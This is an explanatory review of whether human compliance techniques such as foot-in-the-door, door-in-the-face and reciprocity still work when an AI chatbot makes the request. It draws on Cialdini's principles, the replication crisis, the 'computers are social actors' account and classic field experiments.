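# Do human compliance techniques work when the persuader is an AI chatbot?

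## What compliance techniques are and how to tell whether they transfer

A compliance technique is a way of arranging or wording a request that is meant to make people more likely to say yes, without changing what the requester asks for. Salespeople, charities and recruiters have long used such techniques, and social psychologists have tested them in experiments since the 1960s. Chatbots, programs that converse with people in text, can make requests too. Finding out whether the techniques work for a chatbot as they do for a human requester requires testing, with care over what to measure and compare.

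### Compliance and persuasion

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be explicit, as when a fundraiser at the door asks for money, or implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without mentioning voting. Either way, the target recognises that someone is urging them to respond in a particular way. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* distinguishes compliance, which involves no threat of punishment for refusing, from conformity, which carries the threat of disapproval from peers, and obedience, which carries the threat of a sanction from an authority.

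Persuasion is a change in attitude or belief that results from communication. If you read an article about accidents on your street and come to think speed bumps are a good idea, you have been persuaded, even though nobody asked you to do anything. If you sign a neighbour's petition for speed bumps because she is standing there, while still thinking they are a nuisance, you have complied without being persuaded. Compliance and persuasion often occur together, but researchers measure them differently. They measure compliance by counting how many people grant the target request, the one the persuader really wants granted, and they usually measure persuasion by asking people's opinions before and after.

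A compliance technique may need to change only the wording of a request, as in an experiment that Cialdini and Goldstein describe. Davis and Knowles went door to door offering the same holiday cards, always for three dollars. Some households heard just the price. Others heard that the cards cost "three hundred pennies", that this was three dollars, and that it was a bargain. The odd wording followed by the reassurance raised sales over the plain price, but neither part did so alone. The households that heard only the price were a bare-request control, a comparison group that receives only the target request from the same kind of requester. Without that group, nobody could tell whether people bought the cards because of the wording or because they were cheap.

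### The techniques and Cialdini's principles

The main techniques are these:

- Foot-in-the-door: the requester asks for something small, gets it, and then makes the larger target request.
- Low-ball: the requester gets agreement to a deal and then reveals a higher cost.
- Step-by-step commitment: the requester draws out a promise or a series of small agreements on the way to the target request.
- Self-persuasion: the persuader gets people to argue for a view they do not hold, in the hope that their opinion will follow.
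- Door-in-the-face: the requester asks for too much, meets a refusal, and retreats to the smaller target request.
- Reciprocity: the requester gives a gift or does a favour before asking.
- Social proof: the requester points to other people who have already said yes.
- Authority: the requester claims expertise or rank, or cites someone who has it.
- Gradual belief shift: the persuader moves a belief a long way through small steps or repeated exposure.

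Self-persuasion and gradual belief shift are meant to change what people think, so strictly speaking they are forms of persuasion rather than compliance techniques. They still belong with the other techniques here because they draw on some of the same ideas, especially commitment and consistency, the principle that people tend to keep acting in line with a position they have taken or acted on.

That principle comes from a list by Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University. In a 2008 interview, Big Think's *Robert Cialdini Explains Social Psychology*, he called himself a lifelong "sucker" for sales pitches who kept ending up with unwanted magazine subscriptions and tickets to the sanitation workers' ball. He inferred that the way a request is presented must have a psychological effect "separate from the merits of the thing". So he infiltrated training programmes for people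 whose jobs depend on getting others to say yes. He learned to sell cars, vacuum cleaners and portrait photography, and he studied the methods of fundraisers, advertising copywriters, lobbyists and recruiters, including those who recruit for cults.

Rhoads and Cialdini explain the reasoning behind this in *The Business of Influence*. Professionals whose methods work will prosper and teach them to their trainees, while those whose methods fail will drop them or go out of business. Over time the effective methods should accumulate, and those common to many trades should point to the strongest influences on compliance. Cialdini identified six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation (another name for social proof), liking, authority and scarcity. He added a seventh, unity, in the 2021 edition of his book *Influence*, as ThinkAdvisor's *The 'Godfather of Influence' Has a New Way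 to Be More Persuasive* (2021) reports. Unity refers to an identity that the requester and target share.

This reasoning suggests which methods to study, but it is weaker as proof that any one of them works. A car dealer rarely finds out how many customers would have bought without the pitch, so a useless habit can survive alongside a useful one. Rhoads and Cialdini do cite later field tests, including a study of department store clerks in which each of the six principles raised clothing sales. But the professionals Cialdini observed were all human, so even perfect selection among them would show only which methods work for human requesters.

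How much each principle matters also varies between countries. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey by Morris, Podolny and Ariel that asked Citibank employees in four countries about their willingness to help a coworker. Americans considered whether they owed the coworker a favour. Chinese employees considered whether the coworker had ties to someone in their own unit, especially someone senior, and Spanish employees considered whether the coworker had ties to their friends. Germans went by the bank's rules. A chatbot can do someone a favour or cite a rule, but it has no ties to their friends or colleagues.

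### Measuring the size of an effect

The simplest measure of a technique's effect is the difference in compliance rates, in percentage points (pp). If 30% of people agree to the request alone and 40% agree after the technique, the technique added 10 pp. Researchers who pool many studies need measures that also cover outcomes other than yes or no, so they mostly use r and d.

The first of these, r, is a correlation coefficient, which in a compliance experiment describes how closely people's answers track the group they were in. It is 0 if the technique makes no difference, and 1 if everyone in the technique group says yes and everyone in the control group says no. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) converted its results to r wherever possible, partly because r has fixed limits and is familiar to most readers.

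For a yes/no outcome the conversion is short. Code the technique group as 1 and the control group as 0, and code yes as 1 and no as 0. Let p1 be the share who say yes after the technique, p2 the share who say yes to the bare request, and p the average of the two. With groups of equal size, the covariance between group and answer is (p1 − p2)/4. The standard deviation of the group code is 1/2, and that of the answers is √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives:

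r = (p1 − p2) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

If the average compliance rate is one third, an r of .14 corresponds to a difference of about 13 percentage points (2 × √(1/3 × 2/3) × .14 ≈ 0.13), so roughly 40% of people comply when the technique is used and 27% when it isn't. A charity would value 13 more yeses from every hundred people, even though an r of .14 explains only 2% of the variance in people's answers.

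Two studies can have the same r but different percentage-point gaps, because the gap also depends on how many people comply overall. If half of people comply on average, an r of .14 corresponds to 57% against 43%. If only a tenth do, it corresponds to about 14% against 6%, which is a smaller gap, but the higher rate is more than twice the lower one. It therefore helps to know the compliance rates as well as r.

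The other measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When the groups are the same size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of .14 is a d of about 0.28. *Publication bias in psychology* examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In those from social psychology, a quarter of effects had a d below 0.13, half were below 0.33, and a quarter were above 0.64, so a d of 0.28 is slightly below the median.

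### The replication crisis

Many published effects in psychology have shrunk or vanished when other teams tried to repeat them. Nosek and colleagues (2022) note that the 2010s became known as psychology's decade of crisis, although methodologists had warned about the causes for decades. In the best-known early check, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. The original results were statistically significant in 97% of cases, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the repeats were significant, and in social psychology only 14 of 55 (25%) were.

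Small samples are part of the explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* reports that the median social psychology study had around 80 to 100 participants for much of the period from 2004 to 2014. Suppose a technique truly raises compliance from 27% to 40%, as in the example above, and a researcher tests it on 90 people in two equal groups. The study has about a one in four chance of reaching significance, because the observed gap must be at least about 20 pp. Among studies that reach significance, the average observed gap is about 25 pp, nearly double the true 13 pp.

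If journals then publish mainly successful studies, most of the effects readers see will be overstated, a problem called publication bias. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study's plan, before the results are known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may save Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of one this large.

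A third cause is flexible analysis. Researchers choose whom to exclude, which outcome to count and which statistical model to fit, so they can try several combinations and report the one with the best result. Even analysts with no stake in the answer make choices that lead to different results. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), independent analysts reanalysed the data behind 100 published claims, with at least five analysts per claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original paper, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Counting who said yes leaves less room for this than scoring a questionnaire, but researchers can still decide after seeing the data whom to leave out or when to stop collecting more.

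Several remedies address these causes. Preregistration limits what researchers can adjust later by having them publicly file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. Registered Reports remove the journal's incentive to favor studies with successful results. In a multilab study, many laboratories run the same protocol and combine their participants, which produces a large sample and a result that is made public whether or not the effect appears. Ordinary practice has also improved. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* covers 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and finds statistically stronger results over time in every subdiscipline.

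Multilab studies tend to find smaller effects than earlier published research. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* describes a project that retested 28 effects, in which the median d fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared multilab results with meta-analyses of the same 15 phenomena, and the meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, doubt that publication bias, the obvious explanation, can account for the whole gap. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses after removing every significant result in the expected direction, a very harsh correction, and in 62% of them the estimate still exceeded the multilab figure. They suspect that details of method matter more than people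 assume, since a lab that knows an effect well will fit its materials to the local participants, while a multilab study uses much the same materials everywhere.

Under either explanation, pooled estimates from the older compliance literature probably overstate the effect a new team will find. If Lewis and colleagues are right, moving a script from the street to a chat window could also weaken a technique, even when a human is typing.

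*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) provides the best current base rate for replication. The study was part of SCORE, a research credibility programme involving 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, using samples large enough to almost always detect a true effect of the original size. By the usual standard of a significant result in the original direction, 49.3% of all the papers and 49.0% of the psychology papers replicated. About one paper in ten produced a significant result in the opposite direction. The median effect size (r) fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. If a third of people complied on average, an r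 of .25 would mean that 45% complied with the technique and 22% without it, while an r of .10 would mean 38% and 29%.

Some of that decline was inevitable because the teams retested only positive results, and any set of positive results includes some that owe something to chance. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria. Tyner and colleagues also point out that a failed repeat does not prove the original result wrong, and a successful one does not show that the original explanation was right. Still, without other evidence, it is sensible to expect a published finding to have roughly even odds of succeeding when repeated, with a much smaller effect. The classic compliance experiments are older than the papers in this sample, so the base rate fits them only loosely. A direct replication, a new study that repeats the original procedure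 as closely as possible, is much better evidence about any one of them. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, a searchable atlas, pairs more than 4,400 findings with the attempts to repeat them.

### The test of transfer

A technique transfers if it raises compliance over the bare request when an AI uses it, as it does when a human uses it. The first thing to calculate is:

(compliance when an AI uses the technique) − (compliance when an AI makes the bare request)

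The second is the same difference for a human requester, ideally from the same experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, with either a human or an AI asking, and with or without the technique. The invented figures below show why all four groups are useful.

| Requester | Bare request | With technique | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | 45% | +15 pp |
| Chatbot A | 20% | 35% | +15 pp |
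| Chatbot B | 50% | 50% | 0 pp |

In both columns, Chatbot A gets fewer yeses than the human and Chatbot B gets more. But the technique transfers completely to Chatbot A and has no effect when Chatbot B uses it.

An AI's success at persuading people does not by itself show that a technique transferred. The AI may have succeeded because of the facts it supplied, its patience, or its clear writing, which could work just as well without the technique. A study that compares a chatbot using foot-in-the-door with no conversation, or with a human making a bare request, can't separate the technique's effect from the effects of these other factors. A similar problem arises when researchers instruct a chatbot to use a technique and it also writes longer or warmer messages as a result. The cleanest comparison uses identical wording for the target request in every group. For two-step techniques, it also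 helps to include a group that chats with the AI about something neutral for the same length of time, because even brief prior contact may change people's answers.

The human half of the design guards against the opposite mistake, which is blaming the chatbot for a failure that has another cause. Suppose door-in-the-face fails for a chatbot in an online study today, and the only human figure available comes from students stopped on a campus path in the 1970s. The requester has changed, but so have the medium, the decade and the participants. Adding a human requester who types in the same chat window would show whether the change of requester mattered. Tyner and colleagues argue that calling any replication a test of an old claim means taking a theoretical position on which features of the original study were essential. Researchers who study transfer either assume that the requester need not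 be human or test whether that is so.

In all these comparisons, the targets are people. Other studies, including Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), test the same techniques on language models. The results differ by model family and are not evidence about people.

Sample size matters even more here than in the original experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 40%, a study needs about 200 people in each of two groups. Showing that the rise is only half as large for an AI as for a human takes around 6,300 people across the four groups, because the study must estimate the difference between two effects, each measured with error. A study of a few hundred people that finds "no significant difference" between human and AI requesters is therefore weak evidence that the technique works equally well for both.

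## Why people might respond to a machine as they do to a person

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are people. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" (CASA) account. If it is right, a compliance technique that works for a human requester should also work for a machine that seems social enough.

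### The "computers are social actors" account

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people respond to machines as they do to people because of how humans evolved. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked, gave praise or asked for help was a person. People evolved quick, automatic reactions to such behaviour, and computers have not existed long enough for people to evolve separate reactions to machines. Praise on a computer screen should therefore set off much the same reaction as praise from a person.

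*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes the process in terms of social scripts, the learned sequences of behaviour people use in familiar situations such as ordering a beer. Once something triggers a script, people tend to follow it without considering whether it suits a machine. This differs from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that an object has human traits. Someone can insist that a computer has no feelings and still treat it gently. *Machines and mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed the experiments and concluded that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain the results.

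According to Gambino and colleagues, the account applies only to machines that meet two conditions. The machine must give enough social cues, and users must see it as the source of the message rather than a channel for someone else's. An email program fails the second condition because the request in an email comes from whoever wrote it. A chatbot seems to meet both. But nobody has defined how many cues are "enough", which makes the account hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any failed prediction by saying the machine gave too few cues.

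Nass and his colleagues ran dozens of experiments in the 1990s, mostly with desktop computers and prepared text or speech. People rated a computer more favourably when told it was their teammate. They thought a computer with a female voice knew more about relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers. They also preferred computers that flattered them. Nass and Moon add that people return favours to computers, which bears directly on reciprocity, one of the compliance techniques.

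### The politeness experiment

The best-known of these experiments, published in 1994, tested politeness. Reeves and Nass give the example of an author who phones to ask how you liked their book. You would probably say it was fine, but you might be less kind if someone else asked. The experiment replaced the author with a computer.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the procedure from the original scripts:

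1. The student read 20 facts on a desktop computer and rated how much they already knew about each. The experimenter said that the computer chose the facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone got the same 20.
2. The student took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. The computer marked 8 of the 12 answers as correct, whatever the student had chosen, and displayed praise for its own teaching.
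4. The student rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the third on paper.

The researchers kept human touches to a minimum. The computer showed no face, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I". Even so, students who rated the computer on the machine itself gave it an average of 5.6 on the combined scale, against 4.5 from those who rated it on a different one. The ratings in the first group also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

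With ten people in each group, that gap corresponds to a d of about 1.6, more than four times the median effect in social psychology. But a study this small reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is at least about 0.94. So even if the students were being polite, the experiment probably overestimated the effect.

### How the account has fared

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper group. Both remaining groups averaged 5.7, with a similar spread of ratings. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for d is roughly −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original but not a small one.

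Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students in the original study used computers for email and word processing, so a machine that taught and tested them was a novelty, but it no longer was thirty years later. As support, Heyselaar cites earlier studies in which people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

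That pattern is less convincing than it looks. It holds only if text chatbots were already familiar in 2003 while talking navigation systems were still new in 2005, and Heyselaar proposed it after the results were known. The replication also can't show whether the effect faded or never existed. The original study had only ten people per group, so the second is a serious possibility.

Heyselaar raises another possible explanation, which would be consistent with the account. People now expect computers to share data, so participants may have assumed that what they typed into the second computer would reach the first, and been polite on both. Both Dutch groups' scores were level with the polite American group's, which fits this explanation, but comparing average ratings across two countries and three decades provides only weak evidence.

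Gambino and colleagues had already proposed a different revision. They argue that people who deal with machines every day learn separate scripts for them, and follow these as automatically as the scripts they use with people. Someone who closes a shop's chat window before reading the message may be doing this. On this view, experience changes which social responses people give, but doesn't always reduce them. The long-term studies have mixed results. In one that Gambino and colleagues cite, people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months. In one that Heyselaar cites, people who chatted with a bot for three weeks liked it less with each conversation.

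Chatbots built on large language models could revive the original effect, because they write fluently and respond to what people tell them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should hold for them because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Nobody appears to have published the obvious test of this prediction, in which some people rate a language-model chatbot in the same chat and others rate it somewhere else. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments mostly used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, so they offer little guidance about a chatbot that remembers its user.

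If the effect depends on novelty, it should already be weaker among people who use chatbots every day than among newcomers. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* provides a hint that the effect is fading. It repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the 2019 study.

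### The same words from a person or a machine

CASA predicts that people will respond to a machine much as they do to a person. A good test is to keep the messages the same and change only what people believe about their source. Researchers did this well before language models. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) presented an interviewer as either a human or a computer, and people worked harder to engage and appease the supposed human. Shechtman and Horowitz used a structured text conversation in *Media Inequality in Conversation* and also challenged the idea that people treat humans and machines alike. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis pooled comparisons of human and AI persuaders, but it predates most research on today's chatbots.

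The most informative recent experiment is by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. It used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory is. The 334 German students in the main comparison wrote an answer to each question and then read their partner's answer before moving on. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, taking some from real people and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model, writing as fictional students. Half of the participants believed their partner was a person and half believed it was an AI, but both groups read the same sets of answers.

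Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. The average was 4.17 for a supposed human and 3.72 for a supposed AI (d ≈ 0.24). Answers to the supposed AI were also about 8% shorter, though people revealed just as much about themselves, judging by the kinds of words they used.

Participants felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, but they still grew closer to it. Over the conversation, closeness rose by 1.03 points with a supposed AI and by 1.21 with a supposed human. More than half of the final gap therefore existed before the personal questions began, when participants knew little beyond the label and a few basic facts. They seem to have started out cooler towards the supposed AI and then warmed to it nearly as fast as to the supposed human.

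Nobody in this experiment asked for a favour, so it did not measure compliance. It did include a game in which participants could entrust money to their partner, but nearly half handed over the maximum, leaving too little variation to analyse. The "AI" also had a name, a home town and a field of study, unlike most chatbots.

Other studies have similar findings. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people told a chatbot more about themselves and found it more supportive when they thought it was a person. *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* compared four groups, varying whether feedback was attributed to a chatbot or a human teacher and whether it was polite or direct. People rated the source as more benevolent when the feedback was polite, and rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher. Testing whether compliance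 techniques transfer to chatbots requires the same four-group design, but this study measured impressions rather than compliance.

A machine can have an advantage when people fear being judged. *It's only a computer* (2014) predicted that patients in clinical interviews would be less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer and would worry less about the impression they made. That might help a chatbot get honest answers, but it would weaken any technique that depends on people wanting to look good.

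Live conversations are harder to interpret, because the human and the AI write different things. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), people discussed controversial topics in Hebrew with either a human or a language model. According to a summary in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models were as persuasive as the humans even when people knew that they were talking to an AI. Knowing this may still have reduced the models' influence, since better writing can make up for such a loss. In a separate comparison by Kleinert and colleagues, where everyone believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions produced more closeness than real people's answers did (4.48 against 3.85).

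Research on AI persuasion has largely neglected how the source of a message affects people's responses, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026).

Even if people are less receptive to a chatbot than to a person, a compliance technique can still work, because compliance may fall just as much for requests made without the technique. A technique becomes less effective only if it depends on something that people do not find in a machine.

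### What each technique needs from the requester

Some techniques depend mainly on what the target has already done. According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who has signed a petition may conclude that they care about the cause. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict and relieve it by changing one of them. In both theories, the target's own earlier act leads them to comply, so it should matter little whether a person or a chatbot prompted that act.

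*Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* fits this idea. In the study, a chat interface offered some users a ready-made thank-you message to send to a chatbot. Those who sent one reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They may have inferred from thanking the chatbot that it deserved thanks.

A machine could still interfere with self-perception, because what people conclude about themselves depends on why they think they acted. Someone who agrees to a chatbot's small request just to get rid of it has no reason to conclude that they are generous.

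Reciprocity requires more of the requester, because people repay a favour when the giver gave something up for it, and a chatbot does not obviously give anything up. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* notes that people may be less generous to bots partly because bots do not seem to need resources. That cannot be the whole reason, because in earlier experiments people were less generous to bots even when a human received the bots' earnings.

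Some people may feel no need to repay a chatbot, even one that gives freely. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played a cooperation game with language-model agents. Those paired with fair agents expected more cooperation from other players than people paired with humans did. When the agents were altruistic, people were split on whether others would repay the agents or exploit them.

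People keep promises partly because they don't want to look unreliable to someone whose opinion matters to them. Aharoni and Fridlund found that people try harder to impress a partner they believe is human, which suggests that they will be less likely to keep a promise made to a machine. They should be more likely to keep such a promise if other people can see it.

Authority can come from expertise or rank. People may well see a chatbot as an expert, but it has rank only if an institution gives it some. Seeming friendly may not help, as Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. Social proof requires people the target sees as peers. The chatbot doesn't have to be one of them, as long as the target believes what it says about those peers.

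The table applies this reasoning to each technique. The predictions are inferences from the theories, not experimental results. "Survives" means the technique should still raise compliance or change beliefs when a chatbot uses it.

| Technique | What it needs from the requester | Prediction for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Little, if people draw conclusions from their own first yes | Survives |
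| Low-ball | Little, if people stick to a decision for its own sake; more, if they feel they owe the requester | Probably survives |
| Step-by-step commitment | A partner whose opinion matters, where the steps are promises | Weakens, less so if other people can see the promise |
| Self-persuasion | Only a prompt to argue the case | Survives |
| Door-in-the-face | A requester who seems to give something up by retreating | Weakens sharply |
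| Reciprocity | A favour that seems to cost the giver something | Weakens, unless people credit a human or company with the favour |
| Social proof | Believable reports about people who count as peers | Survives |
| Authority | Expertise or rank | Survives for expertise, weakens for rank |
| Gradual belief shift | Time, and arguments that seem sound | Survives |

CASA, by contrast, predicts that if people apply social rules to machines automatically, every technique should work for a chatbot, including door-in-the-face and promises. Those two are therefore the most useful for testing CASA. Success with foot-in-the-door would be weak evidence, because self-perception predicts the same result without any social response to the machine. Success with door-in-the-face would be stronger evidence, but only if people comply to return a concession. If they comply merely because the second request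 looks small next to the first, the technique does not depend on the requester and should work for a chatbot even if CASA is wrong.

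## Asking for something small first: foot-in-the-door

The foot-in-the-door technique uses a small request to make people more likely to agree to a larger one. It was probably the first compliance technique that psychologists tested in experiments. It suits chatbots well because they can easily make one request after another in the same conversation. If self-perception explains the effect, it should matter little who is asking.

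### The inventory and the lawn sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which describes two experiments in California. In one, they telephoned housewives and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the house, cupboards included, to list and classify the household products. Among women the researchers had not contacted before, only 22.2% agreed.

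The other women had received a call three days earlier. Some had answered a few questions about the soaps they used, and 52.8% of them now agreed to the inventory. Others had agreed to answer the questions, but the caller said he was only signing people up and didn't ask any. Of these, 33.3% agreed to the inventory. The caller had only described his organisation to the rest, and 27.8% of them agreed.

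The last two groups tested other explanations. Familiarity with the caller doesn't seem to explain why the women let the men in, since a friendly call with no request raised compliance by less than 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for the call with the survey. It is less clear that the women had to answer the questions rather than just agree to answer them. Compliance was 52.8% among those who answered and 33.3% among those who only agreed, but with 36 women in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

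In the other experiment, researchers asked homeowners to let them put a safe-driving sign in the front yard. According to a Macmillan Learning post for psychology teachers, the sign was massive and poorly lettered, and would have hidden most of the house for seven to ten days. Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had visited most of these homes with a small request.

| Earlier small request | Agreed to the large sign | Number of people |
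|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 24 |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% | 25 |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% | 23 |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% | 21 |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% | 19 |

The bottom row is the most surprising. People who had signed a petition about litter and scenery were nearly three times as likely to accept the billboard as people who had received no earlier visit, even though the petition had little to do with driving or signs. Both requests appealed to public spirit, though, so the experiment doesn't show that any small favour would work.

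Someone other than the first visitor asked for the billboard. This second person did not mention the earlier visit and did not know which group the homeowner was in, so loyalty to the first visitor can't explain the result. Freedman and Fraser also counted everyone they had approached the first time, including the people who turned down the small request. Dropping those people would have removed the least helpful members from the group that got the small request but not from the control group.

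The gap between 76.0% and 16.7% corresponds to an r of about .59, which is very large for social psychology. The estimate is imprecise, though, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 37 to 82 percentage points.

### What people might conclude from their first yes

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a small request comes to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem developed the same idea into self-perception theory. Applied to this technique, it works as follows:

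1. A person does a small favour.
2. They look for the reason they did it, much as they would if they had watched somebody else do it.
3. They find no threat, payment or pressure that would explain it, so they conclude that they are helpful or that they care about the cause.
4. The target request arrives, and saying yes fits this new picture of themselves.

The self-perception account predicts when the technique should fail. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* lists two conditions from the research on commitment: people must feel free to refuse the first request, and they must have no reason beyond goodwill to grant it. People also need some behaviour of their own to draw conclusions from, so they should have to perform the first act, or at least try to. In a field experiment by Dolinski in 2000, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist.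 They could not help him, but when a woman further on asked them to watch her heavy bag, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not been asked for directions.

The prediction about payment has good support. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) phoned people and asked them to spend five minutes discussing pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Among people who had received no earlier call, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% after the unpaid discussion and 33.3% after the paid one. People who can attribute their first agreement to the money have no reason to conclude from it that they are generous.

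A good excuse seems to have a similar effect to money. Uranowitz (1975) had a man ask women in supermarkets to guard his shopping while he looked for either a lost dollar bill or a lost wallet, which is a much better reason to help. Later each woman saw another shopper drop a parcel. In the dollar group, 80% of the women told the shopper, compared with 45% in the wallet group and 35% of women who had guarded nothing. Strictly, this measured spontaneous helping, since nobody made a second request.

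If people who agree to a request come to see themselves as helpful, those who refuse one should come to see themselves as unhelpful. Snyder and Cunningham tested this in a 1975 field experiment, *To comply or not comply*. They asked 30 people to answer 8 questions by phone, expecting almost all of them to agree, and 32 others to answer 50, expecting almost all of them to refuse. Both groups were then asked, on behalf of a different organisation, to answer 30 questions. People who had agreed to the small survey complied more often than a control group, and those who had refused the large one complied less often.

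Children provide a less direct test. Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) reasoned that children under seven cannot yet draw lasting conclusions about themselves from what they do, so the technique should not work on them. They gave children six coupons for toys and asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. Giving up a coupon had no effect on sorting among the five- and six-year-olds, had a borderline effect among the seven- and eight-year-olds, and clearly increased sorting among the ten- and eleven-year-olds. But older children differ from younger ones in many other ways, including how firmly they hold opinions about helping.

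### Trouble for the self-perception account

Gorassini and Olson (1995) tested this most directly. They asked people for a small favour, had them rate their own altruism, and then made the target request. On average, the favour raised both self-rated altruism and compliance, as the theory predicts. But the people who came to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to grant the target request. Compliance rose instead among others whose view of themselves had not changed.

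Dolinski (2009) raises a different objection. In most of the experiments, days or weeks pass between the two requests, and in that time people agree to and refuse many others, such as giving directions or covering a colleague's shift. If every answer changed how people see themselves, their self-image would change constantly, but it is fairly stable. It is hard to see why the effect of one call about soap should outlast everything else. Dolinski proposes that the self-perception happens later. People answer a small request without thinking about it. They draw a conclusion about themselves only when a hard request forces them to think, and they search their memory and find that they recently agreed to something similar.

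The revised version implies that the technique should suit a single chatbot conversation, because people easily remember the first request when the second follows within a few minutes.

Other explanations rely less on people's view of themselves. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) argued that people differ in how much they value being consistent. They measured this with a questionnaire, then phoned people and asked them to fill in another questionnaire with 50 items. Before making that request, they asked some people three quick questions about television. Among people who cared a lot about consistency, 66% complied after the quick questions and 50% complied without them. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 71%. Overall, the technique raised compliance by only about 5 percentage points.

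Crano and Sivacek (1982) proposed that the first favour brings a small reward, such as a smile or thanks, which makes people more willing to help next time. Rittle (1981) thought that a favour that goes well makes helping in general seem less risky. In his experiment people who had helped a child with a vending machine did not rate themselves as noticeably more altruistic, but they did expect fewer problems from helping strangers. (Dissonance theory applies better to techniques that get people to argue for a view.)

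Unlike self-perception, the explanations based on reward and risk depend partly on the requester. If the technique works because the requester thanks people warmly, a chatbot's thanks would have to feel at least a little rewarding. Rittle's explanation would apply if people have some worry about where an exchange with a chatbot might lead and the first request eases it.

### Processes that pull in opposite directions

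Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that a small request can trigger several processes, some of which reduce compliance with the next request, so it is a mistake to look for a single cause. Self-perception, the wish to be consistent and being called a helpful person all increase compliance, while resentment at feeling pressed, the sense of having already done one's share and the discovery that few other people agree all reduce it. Whether the technique works depends on which of these processes are triggered by the way the requests are set up.

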